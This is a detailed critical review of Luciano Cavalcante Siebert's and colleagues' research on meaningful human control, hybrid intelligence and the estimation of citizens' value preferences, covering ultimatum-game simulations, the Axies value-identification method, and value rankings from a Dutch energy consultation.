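# Luciano Cavalcante Siebert on hybrid intelligence and estimating citizens' value preferences

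## Siebert, the Hybrid Intelligence programme and the problem of reading people's values

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert is an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands who works on keeping artificial intelligence under human control. Part of that work concerns how governments, and anyone building AI systems that serve the public, can find out which values matter most to people. With Enrico Liscio, Catholijn Jonker, Pradeep Murukannaiah and others, Siebert has proposed a hybrid participatory system, a public consultation in which citizens choose among policies and write down their reasons. AI agents (programs that act with some independence) estimate each citizen's priorities and check the estimates with them.

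In this work, a value is a standard, such as self-determination or cost-effectiveness, by which a person justifies opinions and actions. A person's value preferences are a ranking of a set of values by their importance to that person in a given context. The ranking can change with the context, so someone may put freedom above safety in ordinary times but reverse the order in a pandemic.

According to TU Delft's *Luciano Cavalcante Siebert*, Siebert studied mechatronics and then took a master's degree and a doctorate in electrical engineering at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil. His doctorate modelled consumer behaviour with ideas from behavioural economics, according to Underline's *Luciano Cavalcante Siebert*. He then became a postdoctoral researcher at AiTech, Delft's interdisciplinary research programme on meaningful human control, before taking up his present post in the university's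 Interactive Intelligence Group.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) adopt two conditions for it from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and ignores humidity. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands it, technically and morally, well enough to answer for what it does. Critics have called the concept ill-defined. In response, they propose four properties that engineers can work on, including an explicit boundary around the morally loaded situations in which a system may operate, and a match between a person's responsibility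 and their power to control the system. They also acknowledge that the tracking condition leaves designers to work out how a system can recognise a moral reason. Estimating people's values is one way to approach that problem, since a system can hardly respond to reasons that nobody has identified.

### Hybrid intelligence and Siebert's place in it

Hybrid intelligence combines human and machine intelligence and is meant to extend human intellect, not replace it. In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) start from the strengths each side had at the time. Machines were better at many pattern recognition and optimisation tasks, while people were better at common sense, collaboration and acting on norms. They want mixed teams that use both sets of strengths, and they divide the problem into four challenges. Collaborative systems have to work with people,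 which requires some model of what a partner believes and intends. Adaptive systems have to keep learning as tasks, teams and preferences change. Responsible systems have to stay within legal and moral limits, and explainable systems have to share their goals and strategies with the people they work with. Akata and colleagues also call for reciprocity between people and machines, which goes beyond the usual arrangement of a human labelling data for a machine.

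A Dutch research centre has the same name and the same four lines of research. The Dutch Research Council gave it 19 million euros from its Gravitation programme, according to Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019). The centre's programme runs from 2019 to 2029 under Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam. The other founding partners are the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht, and Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*.

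Siebert is less closely tied to the programme than their shared vocabulary might suggest. He is not an author of the 2020 agenda, and the University of Groningen does not name him among the applicants for the grant. Jonker is both an author of the agenda and a named applicant, and she co-wrote most of the work on values described here. Siebert's first paper on estimating values, from 2020, acknowledges support only from AiTech. The paper on meaningful human control has thirteen authors, who all list AiTech as an affiliation and write of the "hybrid intelligence community" as a group they agree with. The Hybrid Intelligence Center did partly fund two papers that Siebert wrote with Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah in 2021 and 2022. Siebert and Liscio have kept working together since, for instance on *Taking a SEAT* (2025), a study by Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues of how different readers find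 different values in the same text.

### Three tasks, and why choices are not enough

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023), which cites Siebert's work but which he did not co-author, gives the fullest account of the problem. It divides value inference into three tasks. Identification finds the values relevant to a decision. Estimation works out how each person ranks them. Aggregation combines the individual rankings into one for the group, and the result depends on an ethical choice between a utilitarian rule, which stays closest to the majority, and an egalitarian rule, which keeps the consensus as close as possible to the person furthest from it.

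Errors in one task can look like errors in another. In the paper's example, the estimated value ranking of a citizen named Amber differs noticeably from society's. The list of values may lack something she cares about, the system may have misinterpreted her behaviour, or she may disagree with how it computed society's ranking. Her agent has to talk to her to find out which, and this is the paper's main reason for having people and machines infer values together.

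The simplest method would be to ask people for their rankings, but Liscio and colleagues object that questionnaires often draw incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do in real life. People's actions are also hard to interpret. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who has just installed solar panels. This person may have been motivated by sustainability, saving money, both or neither, and the installation alone does not show which.

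They also draw on a deeper argument that Mindermann and Armstrong made in 2018 about inferring the preferences of irrational agents. Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. An observer who knows neither cannot infer both from behaviour alone, because a chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that favouring simple explanations does not solve this problem. The observer needs something beyond the data, such as an explicit model of how the person decides. This raises the question of how much ambiguity would remain with such a model.

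### Simulated players in the ultimatum game

In *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020) tested this in the ultimatum game, a setting simple enough to search exhaustively. A proposer demands a share of a sum of money and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The sum was 1,000, and each simulated experiment had 16 proposers and 16 responders who met in changing pairs over 20 rounds.

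Two fixed numbers described each simulated player. The first said how much more the player cared about wealth than about fairness, and it determined the demand the player would make on values alone. The second, a weight *w* between 0 and 1, said how far the player followed these values and how far the social norm:

demand = *w* × (demand from values) + (1 − *w*) × (demand from the norm)

A proposer learned the norm by taking the midpoint between the highest demand that responders had accepted and the lowest they had rejected. If responders had accepted 600 and rejected 700, the norm was 650.

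A second program, the profiling agent, used the demands and replies to estimate the two numbers. It had the players' exact decision rule, which Mindermann and Armstrong say an observer needs. It tested 19,392 combinations and kept those that best reproduced the observed demands.

Different combinations of values and weights could still produce the same demand. Suppose the norm is 650 and a proposer demands 600. The proposer may favour 550 and give values and the norm equal weight, or favour an even split of 500 and give values only a third of the weight. With up to four rounds of observation, an average of 69.2 different combinations fitted the same behaviour. After ten rounds, the agent had a unique answer in 57.4% of cases, and with more rounds the share levelled off at about 60%.

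The two proposers in the example would make different demands if the norm changed. At a norm of 750, the first would demand 650 and the second about 667. Both of the study's remedies use this difference. The profiling agent plays a side game as the responder, where its replies do not affect the player's later behaviour, and puts the player in situations the original rounds did not cover. In the first method, the agent asks for the player's next demand, then accepts or rejects it so as to widen the range of replies the player has seen. The second method is counterfactual. The agent asks what the player would demand next if the opponent in a certain round had accepted instead of refusing, and it picks the round for which the answer should be most informative.

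Starting from ten observed rounds, the first method raised the share of unique answers to 86.7% and needed an average of 8.2 further exchanges. The counterfactual method reached 83.5% with an average of 1.8. It did almost as well with far fewer exchanges, which matters when citizens have limited patience for questions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that real people may find it hard to imagine themselves back in a particular round and remember what seemed normal then.

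The result is most convincing as evidence that values are hard to infer. With two values, one norm and full knowledge of the decision rule, between 13 and 17% of cases stayed ambiguous even after questioning, and it is hard to see why a real policy debate would be easier. The result is much weaker evidence that the remedies work on people, because no human took part and the model assumes that values stay fixed. The simulated players also drift away from the human data used to tune them. Their average demand in the first round was 558, close to the human 562, but by the tenth round it had risen to 647, against 584 for people.

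### Axies: finding out which values are at stake

The ultimatum study took wealth and fairness as given. In a real consultation, somebody first has to decide which values to consider, usually by drawing on a general inventory such as that of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose ten values include tradition, power, security and benevolence. A municipality planning its energy supply may learn little from knowing that its residents value benevolence. *Axies* (Greek for "values"), a 2021 paper by Liscio, van der Meer, Siebert and other colleagues, therefore presents a method for drawing up a list of values that fits one context.

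The team used two large sets of opinions collected through Participatory Value Evaluation, an online consultation method in which citizens choose among policy options and can explain why. One set contained 59,461 opinions on lifting Covid-19 restrictions in the Netherlands. The other contained 3,221 opinions on the energy policy of a Frisian municipality, from the survey that Siebert and Liscio later used to estimate individual rankings. Both consultations took place in spring 2020. A translation program put the Dutch texts into English.

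The software chooses which opinions to show, because 59,000 are too many to read in an afternoon. A language model turns every opinion into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each annotator, working alone, then sees the opinion that lies furthest from everything the group has already seen and from the values this annotator has already written down. This is a form of active learning, the practice of choosing which unlabelled examples a human should label next. After each opinion, the annotator may add a value, with a name and some keywords, or revise an earlier one. The annotator stops when new opinions no longer change the list, which took a little over an hour in the study.

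The annotators then meet to merge their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they decide whether to merge the pair, make the difference clearer or leave both unchanged. Finally, they write a defining goal for each value, a sentence on what holding it means in this context. Two groups of three annotators did this for both topics and ended with lists of nine to fourteen values. The energy lists include landscape preservation, energy independence and distrust. The defining goal for distrust is that government and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems.

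Two graduate students with policy backgrounds judged how useful each value would be to a policymaker, without knowing which list it came from. They rated Covid values much higher for Covid policy than for energy policy, and the reverse for energy values. Another 52 people, recruited online, rated how clear the values were, and about four in five values averaged at least 4 out of 5. They also labelled 100 opinions per topic so that the researchers could compare the two groups' lists. Every value in one list overlapped with at least one in the other, which Liscio and colleagues take as a sign that the method gives consistent results whoever applies it. This test is generous, because a single shared opinion counts as an overlap. Some of the matches are still persuasive, such as "economic prosperity" in one Covid list and "economic security" in the other.

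The first evaluation did not compare the Axies values with another list. *What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) added a comparison with Schwartz's ten values and twenty more online participants. The policy judges again found the Axies values more useful in their own context, this time compared with Schwartz's. Laypeople found the energy values less clear than Schwartz's, which had been refined over years, while the Covid values did not differ significantly from Schwartz's in clarity. But when the same laypeople labelled real opinions, they used the Axies values more often and agreed with one another more. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance level. Agreement was poor on average for Schwartz's values, while many Axies values reached a level that counts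 as fair and a few did better.

Fair agreement is still low, as the paper says of all the lists. If three readers cannot agree on which value a sentence expresses, a program trained on their labels has no firm standard to learn from. Liscio and colleagues also never ran Axies without the language model and the active learning, a comparison they leave to future work. The experiments therefore support the lists but give little evidence on whether the hybrid procedure beats six people reading opinions in random order.

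Who drew up the lists matters too. The six annotators and the two policy judges were all highly educated residents of the Netherlands aged 20 to 35. The citizens whose opinions they read had no say in naming the values. Liscio and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their 2023 paper and called for a representative group of stakeholders to take an active part and for the list to change over time.

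## Ranking citizens' values in a Dutch energy survey

Súdwest-Fryslân, the Frisian municipality whose residents' opinions went into the Axies study, wanted citizens to help shape its energy policy. It hoped to avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable energy projects had met. In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in an online Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE). Each had 100 points to divide among six policy options, which the organisers had developed with 45 citizens. Participants could then explain in writing why they had given points to an option. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 explanations, which the researchers call motivations.

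Siebert, Liscio and colleagues used the survey in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (2022) to test whether a program could rank a person's values from their points and motivations. Liscio and colleagues returned to the experiment, with somewhat different results, in the longer paper that contains the solar panel example (journal version 2025).

Four annotators had already marked the words in the motivations that expressed values, and had agreed on a list of 18. The ranking experiments use only five of them:

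- cost-effectiveness: the project should be profitable and waste no money
- nature and landscape: above all, preserving the Frisian landscape
- leadership: someone, often the municipality, should take charge
- cooperation: residents and organisations should work together
- self-determination: residents should be able to make and carry out their own decisions on renewable energy

The researchers kept values with at least 250 mentions, except for "necessity", which had 431. In the appendix to *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues give the counts for all 18 values and explain that they did not consider "necessity" a well-formulated value. The five values they kept account for just under half of all the value labels. A fair distribution of burdens and returns had only 185 mentions, so a resident who cared about that most would get a ranking that leaves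 it out. Liscio and colleagues present the short list as a simplification for showing how the methods work, and the methods can handle longer lists.

### Why written reasons outrank choices

Many different rankings can explain the same choice, so the researchers use people's motivations to narrow them down. But a person's choice and motivation can conflict. For example, someone may give points to an option that other people support for its low cost, but write only about leadership. In such cases, the researchers give priority to the motivation, based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential".

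Scheffler's account, as they present it, separates valuing from desiring. A person can value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting to have them. To value something is to see it as a source of reasons for action and to give those reasons weight in deliberation when they are relevant. Siebert and colleagues illustrate this with a user named Alice, who values online privacy. When her friends discuss careless use of social media, one would expect her to mention it. If privacy never affects her deliberations, she probably does not value it. The researchers conclude that when people choose by weighing their values, those values can be found in the reasons they give.

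This conclusion goes further than Scheffler's claim. Someone who never considers privacy probably does not value it, but people may leave it out of a short survey answer to be brief or because they think it too obvious to mention. Scheffler's account also concerns whether a person values something, while the program has to estimate which of two values matters more to that person.

In the 2022 paper, Alice may share a photo from her conference talk because recognition matters more to her than privacy on that occasion, so her action reveals her ranking. In Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), she speaks up for privacy and then shares a photo of her colleagues. Liscio treats this as a conflict and sides with what she said, reasoning that it resulted from deliberation. But Alice may again have ranked something else above privacy when she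 shared the photo, in which case her action would be the better guide.

### Turning points into a ranking

To compare choices with motivations, the program needs to know which values are relevant to which option. The researchers record this in a value-option matrix, a table of ones and zeros. An entry is 1 if at least 20 motivations for that option, counted across all participants, mention the value. Everyone starts with the same matrix. This is the 2025 version, with the average number of points each option received:

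| Policy option | Average points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. The market decides | 9.39 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
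| 5. Energy storage | 12.96 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Becoming a major energy supplier | 4.71 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The published averages add up to about 93, and neither paper explains the missing points.)

Method C estimates a ranking from choices alone. It gives each value the sum of the points that the person assigned to the options marked 1 for that value:

score of a value = sum over all options of (points for the option × matrix entry)

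In Liscio and colleagues' worked example, a resident gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it scores 100. Nature and landscape is relevant to every option except the third, so it scores 70. Leadership scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, cooperation 80 and self-determination 30. The ranking is therefore cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, self-determination.

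The matrix loses much of the information in the annotators' counts. Leadership appears in 349 motivations for the municipal option and 40 for the residents' option, while self-determination appears in 35 and 305. All four counts are above 20, so all four become ones. As a result, a resident who gives all 100 points to the municipality and one who gives them all to residents' own initiatives get the same ranking, a tie between all five values. Together, these two options received more than half of the points on average.

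The researchers point out that cost-effectiveness always ranks first or joint first under method C, whatever a person chooses. The matrix also limits how other values can rank. Cooperation is relevant to every option to which leadership is relevant, and to one more, so leadership can never rank above cooperation. For the same reason, self-determination can never rank above nature and landscape. In total, the matrix rules out one of the two orders in six of the ten possible pairs of values, however people assign their points.

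### Letting the motivations correct the points

Method M ignores the points and ranks each person's values by how many of that person's motivations mention them. People who wrote little get a ranking of mostly ties, and the 500 participants who wrote nothing get no useful ranking.

Three further methods combine the two sources. The most conservative, TB ("tie breaker"), starts from the ranking that method C produces and changes only the ties. For example, if a resident gives the options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points, leadership and cooperation both score 80. TB then puts cooperation ahead if at least one of the resident's motivations mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership.

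MC gives motivations priority over choices. It looks for a value that the person mentioned but that ranks below one they did not mention. It then assumes that, for this person, the unmentioned value was not relevant to the option in question, changes that matrix entry from 1 to 0, and recalculates the scores.

Suppose the resident who gave 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points wrote only one motivation, which was for the market option and mentioned only leadership. Based on the points alone, cost-effectiveness (100), cooperation (80), and nature and landscape (70) all rank above leadership (60). MC therefore stops counting the market option's 30 points towards cost-effectiveness and cooperation, which fall to 70 and 50. Nature and landscape never received those points, so it stays at 70. Leadership stays at 60 but rises from fourth place to third, above cooperation. Method M would have ranked leadership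 first on the same evidence, so MC is a compromise between the points and the motivation.

MC can only change ones in the matrix to zeros. Thirteen motivations for large-scale generation mention leadership, but the threshold is 20, so leadership has a zero for that option. In these cases, MC can remove points from other values, but it cannot add the points that the person gave because of leadership to that value's score. The matrix also cannot record that an option works against a value, a limitation that Liscio and colleagues acknowledge.

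The fifth method, MO, compares the motivations that one person wrote for different options. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to the municipal option for the sake of leadership and 40 to the residents' option for the sake of self-determination. The first motivation suggests that leadership matters more than self-determination, and the second suggests the reverse. MO removes the conflict by counting the 60 points only towards leadership and the 40 only towards self-determination. But the three values the resident never mentioned each keep all 100 points, so they rank above the two the resident did mention.

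Running MC afterwards corrects this by taking both options' points away from the three unmentioned values, which drop to zero. The final order is leadership, then self-determination, then the rest. The points break the tie that motivations alone would have left between the first two. If MC ran before MO, all five values would be tied and MC would change nothing, and MO would then push the two mentioned values to the bottom. The researchers' combined method runs MO first, then MC, then TB.

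The papers also define MC inconsistently. According to their prose, a value loses its entry only if the person mentions it in none of the motivations. The algorithm printed in the 2022 paper, the thesis and the journal paper omits this condition. Suppose the resident in the first example had mentioned both leadership and cooperation in support of the market option. Cooperation would keep its 80 points and move up to first place under the rule in the prose, but it would fall to 50 points and fourth place under the printed algorithm, even though the resident had named it as a reason. Liscio and colleagues released their code in December 2023. Its public description lists the five methods without mentioning this condition, so the only way to find out which version produced the published scores is to read the code itself.

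### Comparing the rankings with human judgements

To test the methods, the researchers asked two evaluators who knew the survey and had experience with values to judge the value preferences of a selection of participants. For each participant, the evaluators read the points and motivations, then compared up to four pairs of values. They could answer that one value mattered more, that both mattered equally, or that they did not know. They worked independently and received no description of the methods.

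The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them, which left 766. In 269 cases, both had judged the same pair for the same participant. They gave the same answer in 122 of these and different answers in 147. Their kappa was 0.247, which counts as fair agreement. The main results use only the 122 judgements on which they agreed. Liscio gives the scores for every method, as the percentage of human judgements that it matched:

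| Method | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Where both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: choices alone | 23.0 | 29.4 | 27.0 |
| M: motivations alone | 60.0 | 50.5 | 68.9 |
| TB: motivations break ties | 38.7 | 36.9 | 44.3 |
| MC: motivations over choices | 55.0 | 44.9 | 59.8 |
| MO: motivations count for one option | 21.3 | 27.6 | 22.1 |
| Combined: MO, MC, TB | 63.0 | 50.9 | 71.3 |

On the agreed judgements, the combined method did 2.64 times as well as choices alone, down from the ratio of 3.31 that Siebert and colleagues reported in 2022. Both papers give the same number of comparisons and the same kappa, so the change seems to come from the rankings the methods produced rather than the human judgements. The 2022 matrix marks cooperation as relevant to large-scale generation, although only 17 motivations mention it, and the later matrix corrects this to 0. This correction may have lowered the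 ratio, but the journal paper does not explain the fall.

Either ratio makes the combination look better than it is, because choices alone are such a weak baseline. Random guessing among the three usable answers would match a third of the judgements, and method C scored below that. Its low score comes partly from how the researchers picked the pairs. They drew them only from cases where the methods gave different rankings, which is an efficient way to tell methods apart but does not show how often a method would be right about an ordinary pair of values. The rest may come from the matrix, since a method that can never put leadership above cooperation will be wrong about everyone who does. A matrix that used the annotators' actual counts might have made choices look far more informative, but the researchers did not test one.

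Motivations alone are a tougher comparison. The combined method matched 71.3% of the judgements and motivations alone matched 68.9%, a difference of three judgements out of 122. That lead also depends on the order of the steps. With MC before MO, the combined method matched 68%, slightly less than motivations alone. Liscio and colleagues justify their order partly by its better result on these same judgements, so the lead is not independent evidence that points improve the estimate. They call for experiments on other data before anyone relies on the result.

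The evaluators' task also favoured the motivations, because they had to infer a stranger's values from a handful of numbers and some written reasons. If the reasons mentioned only leadership, most readers would conclude that leadership mattered most, and method M would produce the same answer by counting. The test therefore measures whether a program's rankings match those an informed outsider would infer from the same answers. That has some use, since citizens are more likely to take a program's feedback seriously if it makes sense to a human reader. But nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. Liscio and colleagues accept that third-party judgements limit the validity of the result, and say that consulting the participants would be the most effective remedy.

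The choice of method could also change what the municipality learns. Averaged over participants, leadership ranks first when estimated from motivations alone and last, statistically level with self-determination, when estimated from choices alone. The combined method places it in a group with self-determination and cooperation, below cost-effectiveness and nature. The two methods that best matched the evaluators' judgements did so almost equally well, yet they would lead the municipality to different conclusions about how much its residents want somebody to take charge. The 122 agreed judgements are too few to determine which conclusion is closer to the truth.

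### Whether reasons come after the choice

All the methods that did well assume that people's written reasons show why they made their choices. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and reason about them afterwards. The survey followed the same order, with participants dividing their points before explaining the result. If Haidt is right, their explanations may contain whichever value is easiest to defend.

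In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) show how far such explanations can differ from the original answer. They gave people a paper survey on moral principles and on dilemmas then under debate in the media. They used a magician's trick to secretly reverse some of the answers, to see whether participants would defend the views now on the page. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

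People can therefore give fluent and sincere reasons that had no part in their original answer. This doesn't mean they do so whenever they explain themselves, since nobody tampered with the points in Súdwest-Fryslân. But the experiment also gives little reason to trust choices instead. If people accept a reversed answer as their own, their original answer may not have been a firm expression of their values either. Hall and colleagues raise this problem when they ask what attitude surveys really measure.

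In a footnote responding to Haidt, Liscio and colleagues write that they do not aim to model how individuals make moral decisions, and that they treat valuing as a deliberative process in order to support and legitimise participation. This is a reasonable answer if a municipality wants to know which reasons its citizens are prepared to give in public. A council can respond to a citizen's argument that somebody should take charge, whether or not the citizen thought of it before assigning points.

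But the reply does not cover everything the methods assume. Both papers formally define a motivation as including only the values that influenced the choice, which is a claim about what caused it. Liscio and colleagues also want to tell policymakers which trade-offs motivated citizens, to help them design lasting policies. If people construct some of their reasons after choosing, a ranking based on those reasons may be a poor guide to what they will choose or tolerate when the next wind farm is proposed.

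## Resolving contradictions and disagreements about what people mean

When a person's points conflict with their written motivation, the methods that did best in the energy survey give priority to the motivation. Asking the person might be a better way to find out what they meant, and the 2025 paper by Liscio and colleagues proposes a "disambiguation strategy" for doing so. In a live consultation, a language model would label the values in each motivation, because nobody could label thousands of texts by hand in time. An AI agent would then look for conflicts between people's choices and motivations, and ask the people concerned whether it had read their motivations correctly.

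A conflict can arise because the model mislabeled the participant's text, in which case the participant can correct the label. The label may also be right and the participant's points may conflict with their reasons, for example because people do not always act on their values. The agent would then help the participant reflect, and the participant could change the points or add a reason.

Many participants will not want to answer further questions, so the agent has to choose whom to ask. Liscio and colleagues draw on active learning, which was also used to select opinions for the Axies annotators. The agent estimates two value rankings for each person, one from choices alone and one from motivations alone, and starts with the people whose rankings differ most. These people's corrections also become training examples, which should help the model interpret everyone else's motivations.

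### Whom the agent asks first

The agent compares the two rankings using the Kemeny distance, which looks at the order of every pair of values:

distance = ½ × sum over all *j* and *k* of |*C*(*j*, *k*) − *M*(*j*, *k*)|

*C*(*j*, *k*) is 1 if the ranking from choices puts value *j* above value *k*, −1 if it puts *j* below *k*, and 0 if the two tie. *M*(*j*, *k*) is defined the same way for the ranking from motivations. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts every pair twice. A pair therefore adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put its values in opposite orders, 1 if only one ranking ties them, and 0 if the rankings agree. Five values form ten pairs, so the maximum distance is 20.

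Ties have a large effect on this measure. If someone's motivations mention none of the five values, all five tie in the ranking from motivations. If the ranking from choices has no ties, each of the ten pairs of values then adds 1 to the distance, for a total of 10. The average distance in the survey was 8.0, so the agent would treat a person who wrote nothing about these values as more inconsistent than the average participant.

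In the earlier example, the resident's points gave the order cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, self-determination. If this resident writes a lot and the motivations give the same order except that leadership comes first, three pairs are reversed and the distance is 6. A neighbour who assigns the same points but mentions none of the values has a distance of 10. The agent would go to the neighbour first, although only the resident's reasons contradict the points.

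In the experiment, the strategy consistently picked people who had written fewer motivations than average. Liscio and colleagues attribute this to the ties and say that it matches the idea behind the strategy. However, the agent only asks these people whether it has understood what they wrote, and a short text leaves little to correct. Approaching them could be worthwhile if the agent invited them to say more.

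### A test without citizens

To test the strategy, the researchers trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to recognise the five values in the survey's motivations. They started with the labels for 10% of the participants available for training. In each round, the strategy selected 39 more people, the researchers trained the model on those people's labels, and the program estimated the remaining participants' rankings again. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the data for testing.

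They compared the strategy with choosing 39 people at random and with uncertainty sampling, a standard form of active learning that picks the individual texts whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence. They scored the labels with the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against misses. With all the training data, the model reached 0.64, which served as the ceiling. All three methods came close to that score with about 30% of the motivations, and the estimated rankings improved at a similar pace. The disambiguation strategy had no significant advantage over either alternative.

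Random selection would probably require approaching fewer citizens than the strategy to get the same result. The model's performance depended mainly on the number of labelled motivations, and the strategy collected fewer from each person.

Liscio and colleagues also checked how much the model's mistakes change the rankings. Rankings based on its labels were an average distance of 1.88 from those based on the human labels, slightly less than reversing one pair would produce. The standard deviation was 2.88, so some people's rankings changed much more than the average. The average would probably be higher for new texts, because the model was trained on these same motivations.

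When the strategy selected a citizen in this experiment, the program looked up the labels that the original annotators had given that person's motivations, instead of asking the person a question. If the annotators understood the writer, these labels can substitute for the answers of a participant who corrects a misreading, but not for those of one who reconsiders and changes the points. The experiment therefore tested a way to choose training data, not whether talking to people resolves their conflicts.

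### Predicting where readers will disagree

Stored labels are a good substitute only if each text has a correct set of values that a careful reader can find. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, including Siebert and Jonker, question this assumption in *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025). In one of their examples, an argument claims that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked it to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone equal opportunities, while another linked it to achievement and personal security. A majority vote would hide such differences, so the team tried to predict which arguments readers would disagree about. A moderator could then ask the writer a follow-up question.

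They used a public collection of 9,324 arguments that records each annotator's answers. From it they took the eight most frequent values and the four annotators who had labeled the most arguments in common. An argument counted as disputed for a value if the four annotators did not all give the same answer.

The indirect approach was to train models to imitate each annotator and then look for differences between the imitations. Its best version had an F1-score of 0.36, below the 0.51 that the paper gives for random guessing. The direct approach was to train a model to predict whether there would be disagreement, regardless of which annotators disagreed. Its F1-score was 0.71 with BERT, an older and smaller language model, and 0.80 with Llama 3.1.

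The indirect approach is fragile because one wrong prediction out of four can create a dispute or hide one. Wrong predictions were also common. Even with a separate model for each annotator, F1-scores for individual labels ranged from 0 to 0.71 across annotators and values.

However, the comparison may favour the direct approach. For that approach only, Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the data by adding machine-written paraphrases of sentences from the rarer class. When a program guesses at random, the share of the cases it flags that are actually disputed equals the share of disputed cases in the data. That share was 0.53, so the random baseline seems to come from balanced data. If the researchers scored the indirect approach on the original data, where disputes were probably rarer, random guessing would have scored below 0.51 and the indirect approach might have beaten it.

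If some of the paraphrases were in the test data, a model could score well by recognising machine-written sentences, because the paraphrases all belong to one class. Llama did best on the values with the fewest disputes, which presumably needed the most paraphrasing. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that the models may overfit to simpler examples and do worse on subtler values. Testing the models on unaltered sentences would help decide between these explanations.

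If the direct approach works, it could give the agent a better reason to contact someone than the Kemeny distance does. The distance led the agent to people who wrote little, whereas the direct approach would lead it to people whose writing is ambiguous. The paper does not test this use, and it acknowledges that some of the disagreement may be noise from the labelling.

### Predicting how one person reads a text

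An agent can know that readers will disagree about a text without knowing how a particular person understands it. *Taking a SEAT* tested whether a language model could predict this, using 50 motivations from the energy survey. Five computer science students labelled each text for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (the "SEAT" of the title), and for values. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.514 on topics and 0.0144 on values, which is practically chance level.

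The result does not show how well people would agree on the survey's own five values, because the students chose from 54 general labels, such as "be polite" and "have a world at peace", which the researchers grouped into 20 categories. In the Axies experiments, general values produced less agreement than context-specific ones. The students were also told to judge from their own perspectives. The four annotators in the study by Homayounirad and colleagues used categories from the same list of 20, and their agreement was fair to substantial on at least seven of the eight values. Agreement must therefore depend on the texts, the annotators and the instructions as well as the list of values.

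The researchers then asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict each student's value labels. When the prompt contained no information about the student, the model's F1-score averaged 0.217. Adding the student's four other annotations of the same text raised the average only to about 0.24. Also adding nine similar texts that the student had annotated in all four ways raised it to about 0.35. The highest score, 0.444, was for the student who knew most about value theory.

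The cause of this gain is unclear. According to the appendix, the examples also showed which values the student had chosen for those nine texts. The model may have learned how the student tends to assign value labels, and learned little from the sentiments or emotions. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the prompts with only one kind of annotation had the same format and did little better than the baseline. But the study has no condition in which the examples show only value labels, so it cannot separate the two effects.

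The method would also be hard to use in a consultation. Participants who explained themselves in the energy survey wrote fewer than four motivations on average. Few would annotate nine texts in five different ways to help a program interpret a tenth when they could state what they meant directly.

### Whether newer models read values better

These experiments used small models that are now several generations old, as did an earlier one by Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments*. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, arguments from Africa, China, India and the United States. It did almost as well as a BERT model trained for the task. Including examples in the prompt helped, but demonstrating step-by-step reasoning did not, possibly because GPT-3.5 had written the demonstrations itself and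 they were poor.

Newer models do well on clear texts. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to pick the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models gave the reference answer 68.3% of the time on average, and the best model, Gemma-4-26B, gave it 85.9% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other on only 62.4% of the texts.

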